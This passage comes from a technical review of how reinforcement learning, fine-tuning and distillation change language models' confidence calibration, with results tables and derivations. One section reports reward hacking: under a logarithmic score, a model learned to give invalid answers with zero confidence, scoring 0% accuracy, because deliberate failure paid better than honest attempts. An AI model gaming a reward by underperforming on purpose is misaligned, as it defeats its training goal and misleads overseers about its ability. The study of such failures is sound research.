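The covariance equals the variance of R times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong responses. That difference is at most 1, so the expression is never negative for an overconfident model. Training for accuracy therefore moves the model towards calibration or leaves the gap unchanged.

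Suppose a model is right half the time, with 90% confidence, and wrong the other half, with 70% confidence. Its accuracy is 50% and its average confidence is 80%. If training raises the probability of a right response to 60% and leaves those two confidence levels unchanged, average confidence rises to 82%, but the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 30 points to 22.

The conflict arises only if the calibration objective holds the accuracy target fixed at each update. That can happen when a reward compares stated confidence with the success rate in the current group of attempts. Ma and colleagues designed a training method that separates the two rewards. The argument explains why confidence rises more slowly than accuracy, as it did in Qwen3-8B. It doesn't explain why a reward for correctness alone would widen the gap on the training questions. On new questions, a model could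 carry over the extra confidence without the extra accuracy.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models, which are often overconfident after post-training. Ma and colleagues compared the same model before and after RL. A reasoning model could be better calibrated than a chat model even if RL had worsened its calibration. Neither study of released models included the base models, so their results don't show whether reasoning training restores the calibration that other post-training removes.

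Thinking before answering is probably the next most important difference. Stated confidence improved most clearly when models explored alternatives at length, and in Qwen3 this improvement occurred without any change to the weights. Ma and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-8B with thinking off, so although the model still wrote out its solutions, it may have had less opportunity to find reasons for doubt. They also left confidence out of the GRPO training prompts, so any change in stated confidence was a side effect.

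Results can also depend on how confidence is measured. Token-probability confidence may rise because the wording has become more predictable, which needn't affect the model's stated confidence. Across three reasoning models and 17 tasks, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement among a moderate number of samples did. So even when a reasoning model's stated confidence is informative, its sample agreement and token probabilities may be less so.

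The task affects how much accuracy can improve. On mathematics and science questions, reasoning training raises accuracy enough to lower ECE even when confidence stays the same or rises. On factual questions, accuracy hardly changes, so any change in confidence directly affects ECE. Yoon and colleagues found better calibration on factual questions after SFT on reasoning text, while Zeng and colleagues found worse. The format for stating confidence may explain part of the difference. Zeng and colleagues asked for percentages, and when Yoon and colleagues had models write a probability directly, the ECE advantage largely disappeared on NonambigQA. SimpleQA is also much harder, and the models rarely stated low confidence, which hurts calibration far more when they are right 7% of the time than when they are right 70% of the time.

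Some differences remain unexplained. Skywork's extra RL lowered ECE on factual questions in one study and slightly raised it in the other. More importantly, AUROC for stated confidence fell almost to chance on mathematics in Qwen3-8B, but rose in DeepCoder on three of four tests. These runs differed in their starting models, training problems, response lengths and use of thinking, and any of these could be responsible. The next section describes a matched comparison of SFT, RL and on-policy distillation, which avoids some of these differences. Researchers could test whether thinking prevents a drop in AUROC during RL by training two copies of one checkpoint on the same problems, one with thinking on and one with it off, and then testing both copies in both modes.

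## Distillation: whether a student inherits its teacher's calibration

A student model can learn its teacher's confidence along with its answers, but the student usually knows less. Suppose a teacher is right on 90% of a set of questions and states 90% confidence in every answer. A student that also states 90% but is right only 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.30, while the teacher's is zero. The student would be calibrated if it stated 60%, but the teacher's output doesn't contain that number. How much of the teacher's confidence the student copies depends on the form of distillation and the kind of confidence.

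### What each form of distillation can transmit

Training a student on a teacher's written answers is SFT on text the teacher wrote. Like most fine-tuning data, that text contains no information about the student's mistakes. If the teacher always writes "90%", the loss is lowest when the student always does too.

The student's sampling-based confidence can be better, because the training loss is a proper scoring rule. A student that fits the text well gives its top answer a probability that matches how often the teacher gives that answer. Suppose the two agree on 60% of questions and the teacher is wrong on 10%. The student's confidence should average about 60%, and its accuracy must be between 50% and 70%, because agreeing with the teacher differs from being right only on the questions the teacher gets wrong. This holds only for questions like those in training. Developers often keep only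 the teacher's correct answers, which tends to remove the hardest questions and could make the student overconfident on them.

A student that trains on the probabilities its teacher assigns to every possible next token minimizes KL(teacher ‖ student). This objective has the same optimum as training on unlimited samples of the teacher's text. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that it transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration.

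The student can also inherit errors in the teacher's probabilities. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher averaged 74.5% confidence on multiple-choice questions but was right on 44.7% of them. Its student averaged 48% confidence and was right on 26.6%. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the teacher's internal activations. The probe was nearly calibrated, with 52% confidence and 50.3% accuracy. A student trained on the probe's probabilities had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy, a gap of six points instead of 21. It was still more overconfident than the probe, as expected, since the student knows less.

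Other studies improve the teacher's probabilities before the student learns from them. *FIRST* (2024) found that fine-tuned teachers were overconfident in their top token and underconfident in the others, and it recalibrates these probabilities. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) reports that students of calibrated teachers had a lower ECE when the test data differed from the training data.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher supplies probabilities for each token of the student's own text, which could give the student information about its own errors. If the student answers incorrectly and then writes "90% confident", a teacher that can detect the error might give those words a low probability.

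However, on-policy distillation usually minimizes the reverse divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), which can make a student overconfident even when its teacher is calibrated. Suppose the student can't tell two kinds of question apart. On 60% of the questions the teacher gives answer A a probability of 0.99, and on the other 40% it gives answer B a probability of 0.99. If each answer is a single token, the student's best probability for A under the two objectives is

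$$\text{KL(teacher ‖ student):}\quad 0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.598$$

$$\text{KL(student ‖ teacher):}\quad \frac{99^{0.6}}{99^{0.6} + 99^{0.4}} \approx 0.715.$$

A is correct on 59.8% of these questions, so the student trained with the reverse divergence is overconfident by about 12 points. The distortion grows with the teacher's confidence. When the teacher's confidence is 0.999, the student's probability for A rises to about 0.80.

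On-policy distillation may also be slow to correct tokens in which the student is already confident. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, studied a common version that uses only the token the student sampled. The size of the update to that token's score is

$$|\ln p_T - \ln p_S|\,(1 - p_S),$$

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for it. If the student gives a token 0.95 and the teacher gives it 0.60, the update is 0.46 × 0.05 = 0.023. The student receives a much stronger correction when it samples a different token, but that happens only one time in twenty.

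In their main experiment, which used a 1.7-billion-parameter student, about 72% of sampled tokens had a student probability above 0.9, but these tokens received only 2.4% of the total gradient. This may be partly because the teacher agreed with many of them. Cao and colleagues replaced the update with the plain difference in probabilities (0.35 in the example). This raised the confident tokens' share of the gradient to 46.5% and average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 44.4% to 51.8%. The teacher's corrections to confident tokens therefore seem to contain useful information that has little effect under the usual objective.

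### A teacher that has seen the answer

Some recent methods use one model as both student and teacher. The teacher copy gets extra information, such as a correct solution, and scores what the student copy wrote without it. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how two of these methods, SDFT and SDPO, affect stated confidence. The teacher gets a reference solution from the dataset in SDFT and a successful attempt by the model itself in SDPO.

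The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, with thinking turned off, on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on a tool-use task that requires choosing the right software function. Each response ended with a confidence between 0 and 1. The table lists results for the starting model, SDFT and SDPO, in that order. The gap is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Gap |
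|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 31.0% / 49.1% / 80.6% | 89.7% / 97.2% / 93.5% | 58.7 / 48.1 / 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 64.7% / 67.6% / 66.2% | 97.1% / 99.6% / 97.3% | 32.4 / 32.0 / 31.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | 33.8% / 45.2% / 63.0% | 83.1% / 88.2% / 94.9% | 49.3 / 43.0 / 31.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 54.4% / 67.6% / 68.0% | 91.1% / 98.1% / 98.5% | 36.7 / 30.5 / 30.5 |

Confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them narrowed every time, although Zhang and colleagues write that distillation widened it. The models were still severely overconfident after distillation, but less so than before. The problem isn't specific to distillation, since SDPO had a lower ECE than ordinary GRPO in three of the four combinations of model and task.

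The effect on discrimination varied. The paper measures how often a right answer received strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, which is like AUROC except that ties count as zero. For Qwen3-8B on tool use, SDFT lowered this score from 0.396 to 0.085. Average confidence was 99.6%, so nearly every answer must have had the same top rating. On the same task, SDFT raised Olmo's score from 0.351 to 0.503. In further SDFT runs on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, average confidence stayed close to 100% at every size.

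Zhang and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to information that only the teacher has. A model that succeeds 50% of the time on its own might succeed 95% of the time when shown a solution. The teacher's near-certainty is then justified, but the student has to imitate it without seeing the solution. The reverse divergence makes the problem worse, because a teacher that has seen the answer resembles the teacher in the example above, which is 99% sure on every question.

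In SDFT, the worked solution in the teacher's prompt ends with "Confidence: 1.0", and the teacher may favor high confidence partly because it is copying that line. The experiments don't rule out this simpler explanation. Removing the line but keeping the rest of the solution would show how much each cause contributes.

### Replacing the copied confidence

The remedy in *The Illusion of Certainty*, called CaOPD, gives the student a confidence target based on its own performance:

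1. The student attempts each training question several times, usually eight, without the extra information.
2. A program checks the attempts and calculates the share that succeeded.
3. That share replaces the confidence at the end of the student's response and in the solution shown to the teacher.
4. Distillation then proceeds as before.

If five of eight attempts succeed, the target is 0.625. In the opening example, the student would learn to state about 60% instead of copying 90%. The next table shows the change from adding CaOPD to each method.

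| Model and task | SDFT: accuracy | SDFT: ECE | SDPO: accuracy | SDPO: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 49.1% → 50.0% | 0.486 → 0.266 | 80.6% → 80.3% | 0.157 → 0.141 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 67.6% → 70.6% | 0.321 → 0.228 | 66.2% → 70.9% | 0.298 → 0.133 |
| Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | 45.2% → 44.8% | 0.429 → 0.176 | 63.0% → 64.0% | 0.286 → 0.241 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 67.6% → 72.1% | 0.304 → 0.177 | 68.0% → 67.6% | 0.314 → 0.180 |

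ECE fell by more than accuracy rose in every case, so higher accuracy can't explain the better calibration. Discrimination also improved. Qwen3-8B's score on tool use, for example, rose from 0.085 to 0.555.

The models were still far from calibrated. After SDFT with CaOPD, Qwen3-8B's average confidence on tool use was within a point of its accuracy, which the paper presents as excellent alignment. But its ECE was 0.228, so the model must have been overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others by similar amounts.

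Another limitation is that the target is the chance of solving the question, so right and wrong attempts at the same question receive the same number. Training therefore does not reward the model for using information from a particular attempt.

The improvement carried over only partly to a new task. When Qwen3-8B was trained on tool use and tested on chemistry, its ECE was 0.358 with CaOPD and 0.599 with SDFT alone, but CaOPD's discrimination was no better (0.348 against 0.353). CaOPD also works without an answer key. On chemistry, comparing the student's attempts with an answer from the better-informed teacher gave an ECE of 0.271, almost the same as the 0.266 from checking them with a program.

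### SFT, RL and distillation on the same model

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, made three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained each differently on problems from the same mathematics datasets. The SFT copy trained on correct solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The RL copy trained with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. The third copy used on-policy distillation, with the same R1 model as its teacher, which is larger than the student and isn't given the answer.

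The researchers measured how strongly the model favors a few next tokens by averaging the negative log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If all 20 are equally likely, the score is 3.0. If one has a probability of 0.99 and the others share the rest, it is about 7.2. These scores come from token probabilities but aren't probabilities of being right, so the study can't report an ECE, and its results concern ranking instead.

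The researchers scored each model's first-token distribution before it wrote anything and tested whether the scores were higher for problems the model would solve by majority vote. They then had the model write 256 solutions to each problem and compared a vote among all of them with a vote among the most confident 10%. The table averages the results over four mathematics tests.

| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
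|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RL | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The distilled model's early confidence predicted difficulty best, though only slightly better than the starting model's. The RL model's AUROC of 0.320 is worse than chance, but its confidence is still informative, since reversing the ranking would give 0.680, higher than the distilled model's score. RL seems to have made the model more confident in its first token on problems it would fail. The first token is usually the opening word of a solution, so this may reflect phrasing more than any estimate of difficulty.

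The order changed after reasoning. Filtering by confidence clearly helped only the RL model, and more than half of its average gain came from AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems. The losses for the other two models are harder to interpret, because a vote among about 26 solutions can be less accurate than a vote among 256 even if the 26 are chosen at random. Li and colleagues didn't report results for a random selection.

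In the distilled model, correct solutions had higher confidence than incorrect ones early in the reasoning, but lower confidence later. One possible cause is that the teacher scores each token given the text so far, so once the student has made a mistake, the teacher may confidently predict how the mistaken argument continues. Using only confidence from the first 60% of each solution raised the filtered vote from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below the vote among all solutions.

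Confidence was also useful for stopping weak solutions early. With 30% of the usual tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 18.8% to 26.9% for the SFT model and from 20.8% to 26.5% for the distilled model. The RL model gained only about a point with the same limit, because its confidence didn't separate good solutions from bad ones until it had committed to an approach.

### Why both studies can be right

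The two studies measured different things, which could explain why they seem to disagree about on-policy distillation. A distilled model could state 97% confidence in nearly every answer and still spread its first-token probabilities more widely on hard problems. Its stated confidence would then be badly calibrated, even though its first-token probabilities ranked problems by difficulty fairly well.

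The teachers also differed in what they saw. Zhang and colleagues' teacher had seen a solution, so its certainty didn't depend on how hard the problem was for the student. Li and colleagues' teacher saw only the problem, so the student could learn something about difficulty from its uncertainty. To separate the effect of the teacher from that of the measure, researchers could ask Li and colleagues' models to state their confidence, then repeat the distillation with a teacher that sees the solution.

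In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher, Qwen3-14B, to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, based on whether web searches supported the step's claims, and to leave unreliable material out of its answer. They gave smaller models the same training, then used the teacher to score the smaller models' own reasoning and labels. This on-policy distillation raised the average factuality score from 63.2 to 66.1 for a 4-billion-parameter student and from 69.1 to 70.6 for an 8-billion-parameter one. The labels also ranked steps better than the original models did when asked to judge them, but the paper doesn't report ECE.

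### Student agents

Small differences in ability matter more when a model works as an agent, taking many steps to finish a task. Suppose a task has ten independent steps. A teacher that completes each step 99% of the time finishes the task about 90% of the time, while a student that completes each step 95% of the time finishes only about 60% of the time. A rule that correctly predicts 90% success for the teacher would overestimate the student's success rate by about 30 percentage points.

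Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, call this the calibration-transfer gap. They start with an estimator R that turns the record of a task so far, h, into a probability of success, and assume that it is calibrated on the teacher's runs. The gap is its largest error on the student's runs:

$$\Delta = \sup_c \bigl|\,P(\text{success} \mid R(h) = c) - c\,\bigr|.$$

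The gap can grow because the student fails in situations that the teacher could handle. The student's early mistakes also lead it into situations that the teacher rarely encountered, especially in longer tasks. On-policy distillation might help with these unfamiliar situations, since the student trains on its own runs, but Lin and colleagues, who classified 120 papers in their survey, found no test of whether it does. They describe the transfer of calibration to smaller student agents as "largely untested".

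## Experiments that restore calibration

The repair that needs the least compute leaves a model's weights alone and changes only how its probabilities become a confidence. The standard method of this kind is temperature scaling, which applies a temperature T to the model's probabilities. A value above 1 brings them closer together. A developer chooses T by trying values on questions with known answers. If a model gives one of four options 97% of the probability and the others 1% each, T = 2.5 changes these to 67.5% and 10.8%. The top answer remains the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

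*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tried adjusting the temperature of a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model's token probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. The theory of reward training suggests why a single temperature can correct most of the miscalibration. In the earlier example, a temperature of 5.7 would turn the inflated confidences of 77%, 99.2% and 99.996% into 55%, 70% and 86%, close to the original 55%, 70% and 90%. The paper warns that more intensive RL might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can undo.

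Rescaling can't separate confidences that training has made equal. Suppose a model is right on 70% of one kind of question and 90% of another, and training has pushed its confidence to 99% on both. Rescaling has to replace 99% with the same number for both. If the two kinds are equally common, the best choice is 80%, which gives an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. With two answer options, temperature scaling never changes the order of the confidences, so AUROC stays the same. With more options, it can change the order of some confidences, but it adds no information about which answers are right.

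A temperature can also fail on new questions, because the best value depends on how accurate the model is. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fitted temperatures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of four question sets and tested them on the other three. On average, ECE was 0.089 higher on those three than on the set used for fitting.

### Using the base model's confidence

If the base model is better calibrated than its post-trained successor, it can provide confidence scores for the successor's answers. In the simpler version of BaseCal, the post-trained model answers a question, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens, given the question.

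This requires running two models. A version that uses less compute trains a linear map from the post-trained model's final internal state to the base model's, then applies the base model's output layer. Training the map requires questions but no correct answers. The table shows the ECE of token-probability confidence, averaged over post-trained Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo 2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Of the four methods, only temperature scaling uses correct answers.

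| Test | Model's own probabilities | Temperature scaling | Base model's probabilities | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.070 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.084 | 0.264 | 0.286 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.078 | 0.181 | 0.195 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.082 | 0.277 | 0.320 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.143 | 0.041 | 0.058 |

Using the base model's probabilities cut ECE by more than half overall, but left large errors on three of the five tests. These errors don't contradict the theory of pretraining, because it doesn't cover the average token probability of an answer that another model wrote.

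The base model can add information, unlike a temperature. On MMLU, the two methods gave Llama almost the same ECE (0.038 for the base model and 0.031 for temperature scaling), but the base model's Brier score was much better (0.147 against 0.202). Both methods scored the same answers, so accuracy can't explain this gap, which is also too large to come from calibration error. The base model's confidence must therefore vary more with whether the answer is right. On TriviaQA, the two Brier scores were nearly equal.

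Tan and colleagues also report that answers above any confidence threshold were more accurate with BaseCal. This is weaker evidence that BaseCal ranks answers better, because it lowers confidence, so fewer answers exceed any threshold.

Their results for the stages of Olmo 2 depend on how confidence is measured. On TriviaQA, the ECE of token-probability confidence rose from 0.163 after SFT to 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reasoning RL, while the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.300 to 0.227 and then 0.205. With the linear map, token-probability ECE was 0.058, 0.027 and 0.031 for the same three stages, so the later stages had not destroyed the information needed to correct the calibration.

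The method requires access to the base model or its output layer, which most users of commercial models don't have. Tan and colleagues did not test it on reasoning models, which generate thousands of tokens before answering. The probabilities the base model assigns to those tokens would vary for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

### Fine-tuning after preference optimization

Xiao and colleagues restored calibration by changing the weights. They took four models that had already gone through RLHF or DPO and fine-tuned them on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with correct answers, which brought back a proper loss. They tested the models on 2,000 more questions from the same three datasets and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training. A second version of their method also trains the model to predict the text of each question and adds a penalty for miscalibration.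 The table averages the results for the four models, with confidence again measured by token probability.

| Method | Same datasets: accuracy | Same datasets: ECE | ARC-Challenge: accuracy | ARC-Challenge: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 0.174 | 68.1% | 0.118 |
| Temperature scaling | 57.8% | 0.080 | 68.1% | 0.076 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 60.0% | 0.045 | 72.8% | 0.042 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers, with penalty | 77.9% | 0.083 | 72.2% | 0.075 |

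Fine-tuning on answers gave the lowest ECE in both settings, and accuracy rose too little to explain the whole improvement. Scores on tests of general assistant behavior barely changed, so the fine-tuning did not undo what the models had learned from preference optimization. However, on ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did about as well for Llama and better for Vicuna. All the calibration tests use questions with lettered options.

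Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between the two versions with a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. A model below the threshold, in what they call the calibratable regime, can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while a model above it, in the non-calibratable regime, must keep some calibration error. They place the original models below the threshold and the models with the large gain in accuracy above it.

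The threshold depends on which corrections a model can make. A model that is right 85% of the time can always reach zero ECE, without losing accuracy, by assigning exactly 85% confidence to its top answer on every question. The "non-calibratable" models are therefore better described as models that this kind of fine-tuning did not make both highly accurate and well calibrated. Their extra accuracy also seems specific to the training datasets, since on ARC-Challenge they did no better than the models that learned only the answers.

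The penalty for miscalibration groups the training questions by confidence and moves each group's confidence towards its accuracy. When the researchers trained on the penalty alone, ECE fell almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing, so a method that trains for calibration must also reward correct answers.

### Adding a proper scoring rule to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the two goals in reasoning RL. In their method, RLCR, the model reasons, answers, discusses what it might have got wrong, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

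$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The second term is the Brier score with a minus sign. Suppose the answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any answer, the best confidence to state is q = p, which makes the last term zero and gives an average reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70% and 0.43 if it states 95%. An answer with a 30% chance earns at most 0.09 on average. With the linear bonus in PPO-C, the model instead always does best by stating 0% or 100%.

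Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score here. With a logarithmic score, the expected reward for an honest report is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

At p = 0.1 this is 0.1 − 0.230 − 0.095 = −0.225. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence receives exactly 0, so deliberate failure receives a higher reward than an honest attempt until p reaches about 0.65. Under the Brier score, an honest attempt at p = 0.1 receives 0.01, which is more than the 0 for deliberate failure.

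Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options, then predicted the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, the model learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, so it had perfect calibration but 0% accuracy. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. This collapse did not occur on ordinary questions, where accuracy was 59.5% with the logarithmic score and 62.1% with the Brier score.

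In the main experiment, researchers trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table shows stated confidence, except in the classifier row. The classifier is a separate model trained to predict whether the RL model's answers are right.

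| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: ECE | Six other tests: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RL for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same RL model with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

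Correctness-only RL raised average stated confidence from about 93% to nearly 100%, as estimated by adding ECE to accuracy. Its ECE still fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points, but ECE rose on the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed. RLCR improved both ECE and AUROC by a wide margin, so it did more than lower confidence uniformly.

RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty, which could explain some of the improvement. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

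Results were weaker in some other settings. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the classifier did equally well on ECE and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). When they trained Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, RLCR lowered ECE only from 0.36 to 0.23.

### The cost in accuracy

Three later papers, including *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), trained models with RLCR for comparison with their own methods. Each table cell gives the result for correctness-only RL first and RLCR second. ECE is measured on stated confidence.

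| Study and test | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Finlay and colleagues, mathematics, 7B model | 78.9% → 78.6% | 0.211 → 0.092 |
| Finlay and colleagues, mathematics, 30B model | 83.3% → 82.6% | 0.162 → 0.029 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.372 → 0.139 |
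| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.199 → 0.159 |
| Fan and colleagues, code | 58.1% → 55.3% | 0.182 → 0.075 |

RLCR lowered both ECE and accuracy in every comparison, though several of the accuracy losses are small enough to be chance. The losses can be larger on hard tests. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 40.0% after correctness-only RL and 32.8% after RLCR, a difference of only about two of the test's 30 problems. On the easier MATH-500, RLCR was slightly ahead.

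The proof that accuracy still pays concerns the best possible policy, not how quickly training finds it. If a right and a wrong answer both come with stated confidence q, their rewards differ by

$$\bigl[1 - (1-q)^2\bigr] - \bigl[-q^2\bigr] = 2q.$$

The difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect answer is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.2 at 10%, compared with 1 under a plain correctness reward. A model that has learned to report low confidence on hard problems therefore gets a weak signal when it solves one. Standard GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of attempts, which cancels some of this effect, so the weak signal may not be the whole explanation.

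### Separating the two rewards

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the gradient conflict discussed earlier, which arises only if the calibration target stays fixed while accuracy improves. Their decoupled method avoids this conflict by applying the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence number.

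On five mathematics tests, the method reached an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128. Its main gain over RLCR was 4.3 points of accuracy, since RLCR's ECE was only slightly higher, at 0.139. When the researchers kept their rewards but removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

The confidence reward can favor miscalibrated confidence. It is minus the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the attempt's own correctness with the success rate of its group. Suppose the two have equal weight and six of ten attempts succeed. The target is then 0.8 for a right attempt and 0.3 for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which of its attempts are right should say 60%, but saying 80% gives the smallest average absolute distance. If the reward used squared distance, 60% would earn the highest average reward.

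This may be why the method did less well when another group used it. Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with it, and ECE on mathematics was 0.217, no better than the 0.199 from correctness-only RL, though AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.848.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A single stated confidence has to reflect both the difficulty of the question and the quality of the particular attempt. In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues have the model state one confidence before it reasons and another after it answers. The reward uses squared distance to compare the first confidence with the success rate of all attempts at the question, and the second with whether this attempt was right. CaOPD also uses that success rate as its target.

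The researchers retrained simplified versions of earlier methods under the same conditions and evaluated the final stated confidence. With a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, CALIBER had an ECE of 0.028, against 0.059 for the best method that states a single confidence number, and the highest AUROC, at 0.806. With a 30-billion-parameter model, CALIBER's ECE was 0.022 and RLCR's was 0.029, but RLCR had a slightly higher AUROC. One method that states its confidence only before reasoning had an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508, which means it gave nearly the same confidence for every question.

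Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets to test whether the pairing of numbers and targets matters. On mathematics, the smaller model did slightly better with the swap (an ECE of 0.024). On all three tests unlike the training data, both models had a lower ECE with the original pairing. On GPQA, for example, the larger model's ECE was 0.025 with the original pairing and 0.143 with the swap. The swapped version also followed a different training schedule, so the targets may not explain the whole difference.

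CALIBER's in-domain results, like its rivals', are probably somewhat too favorable, because the researchers chose which checkpoint of each model to report by its ECE and AUROC on the same mathematics questions used for those results. The second confidence score also adds less than the design suggests. On unfamiliar tests, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of five points after a right answer and fell by less than four after a wrong one.

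### A narrow starting range

GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same question. If a model writes "95%" in all eight attempts, GRPO can't learn whether "60%" would have received a higher reward. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything at once, the early number collapsed to a few values for this reason and never recovered. They solved the problem by first training only the early number, for 400 of the smaller model's 500 steps, until its values were spread widely enough. CalibSFT, another method from 2026, addresses the same narrow starting range.

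### Noisy and repetitive numbers

Fan and colleagues argue that writing confidence as text is a limitation. If the right confidence is 70% but a model writes "60%" half the time and "80%" the other half, its squared error is on average 0.01 higher than if it always wrote "70%". The simplest way to avoid this penalty is to stop varying the number. In practice, models trained with RLCR or the decoupled method used only a few distinct values, and often gave right and wrong answers the same one.

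When a model's stated confidence ranks its answers poorly, its token probabilities can still contain information that would rank them better. For the correctness-only model, Fan and colleagues replaced the sampled confidence number with the average of all the numbers the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.775 to 0.864 without retraining, while ECE hardly changed (0.199 to 0.192).

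Their method, CREDO, sets aside two tokens, H and L, and defines confidence as

$$c = \frac{P(H)}{P(H) + P(L)}.$$

This number doesn't depend on sampling and can take any value between 0 and 1. Training can also adjust it directly, using the gradient of the squared error, instead of relying on rewards for sampled numbers. CREDO keeps the decoupled method's separation of answer and confidence, and gives more weight to attempts whose outcome differed most from the model's confidence.

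The next table shows each model's accuracy on the half of its answers in which it was most confident, averaged over three training runs. It also gives the number of distinct thresholds at which a user could reject answers.

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: thresholds | Code: accuracy | Code: thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 92.7% | 21 | 79.7% | 17 |
| RLCR | 95.2% | 15 | 80.9% | 12 |
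| Decoupled method | 95.8% | 22 | 86.3% | 10 |
| CREDO | 98.6% | 372 | 88.5% | 932 |

CREDO's advantage over the decoupled method is clearer in mathematics than in code, where the two results are close enough to count as a tie. Some of its lead comes from answering more questions correctly.

CREDO again trains confidence towards a mixture of the attempt's correctness and the group's success rate, but it uses squared error, so average confidence should match average accuracy. The mixture still pulls confidence in individual answers towards the model's success rate on the question. With equal weights and eight attempts, if an answer has a 90% chance of being right and the model solves the question 60% of the time, the ideal confidence under this training is only 77%. CREDO's confidence is also a token probability, so users see it only if the application displays it.

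### What the models learn

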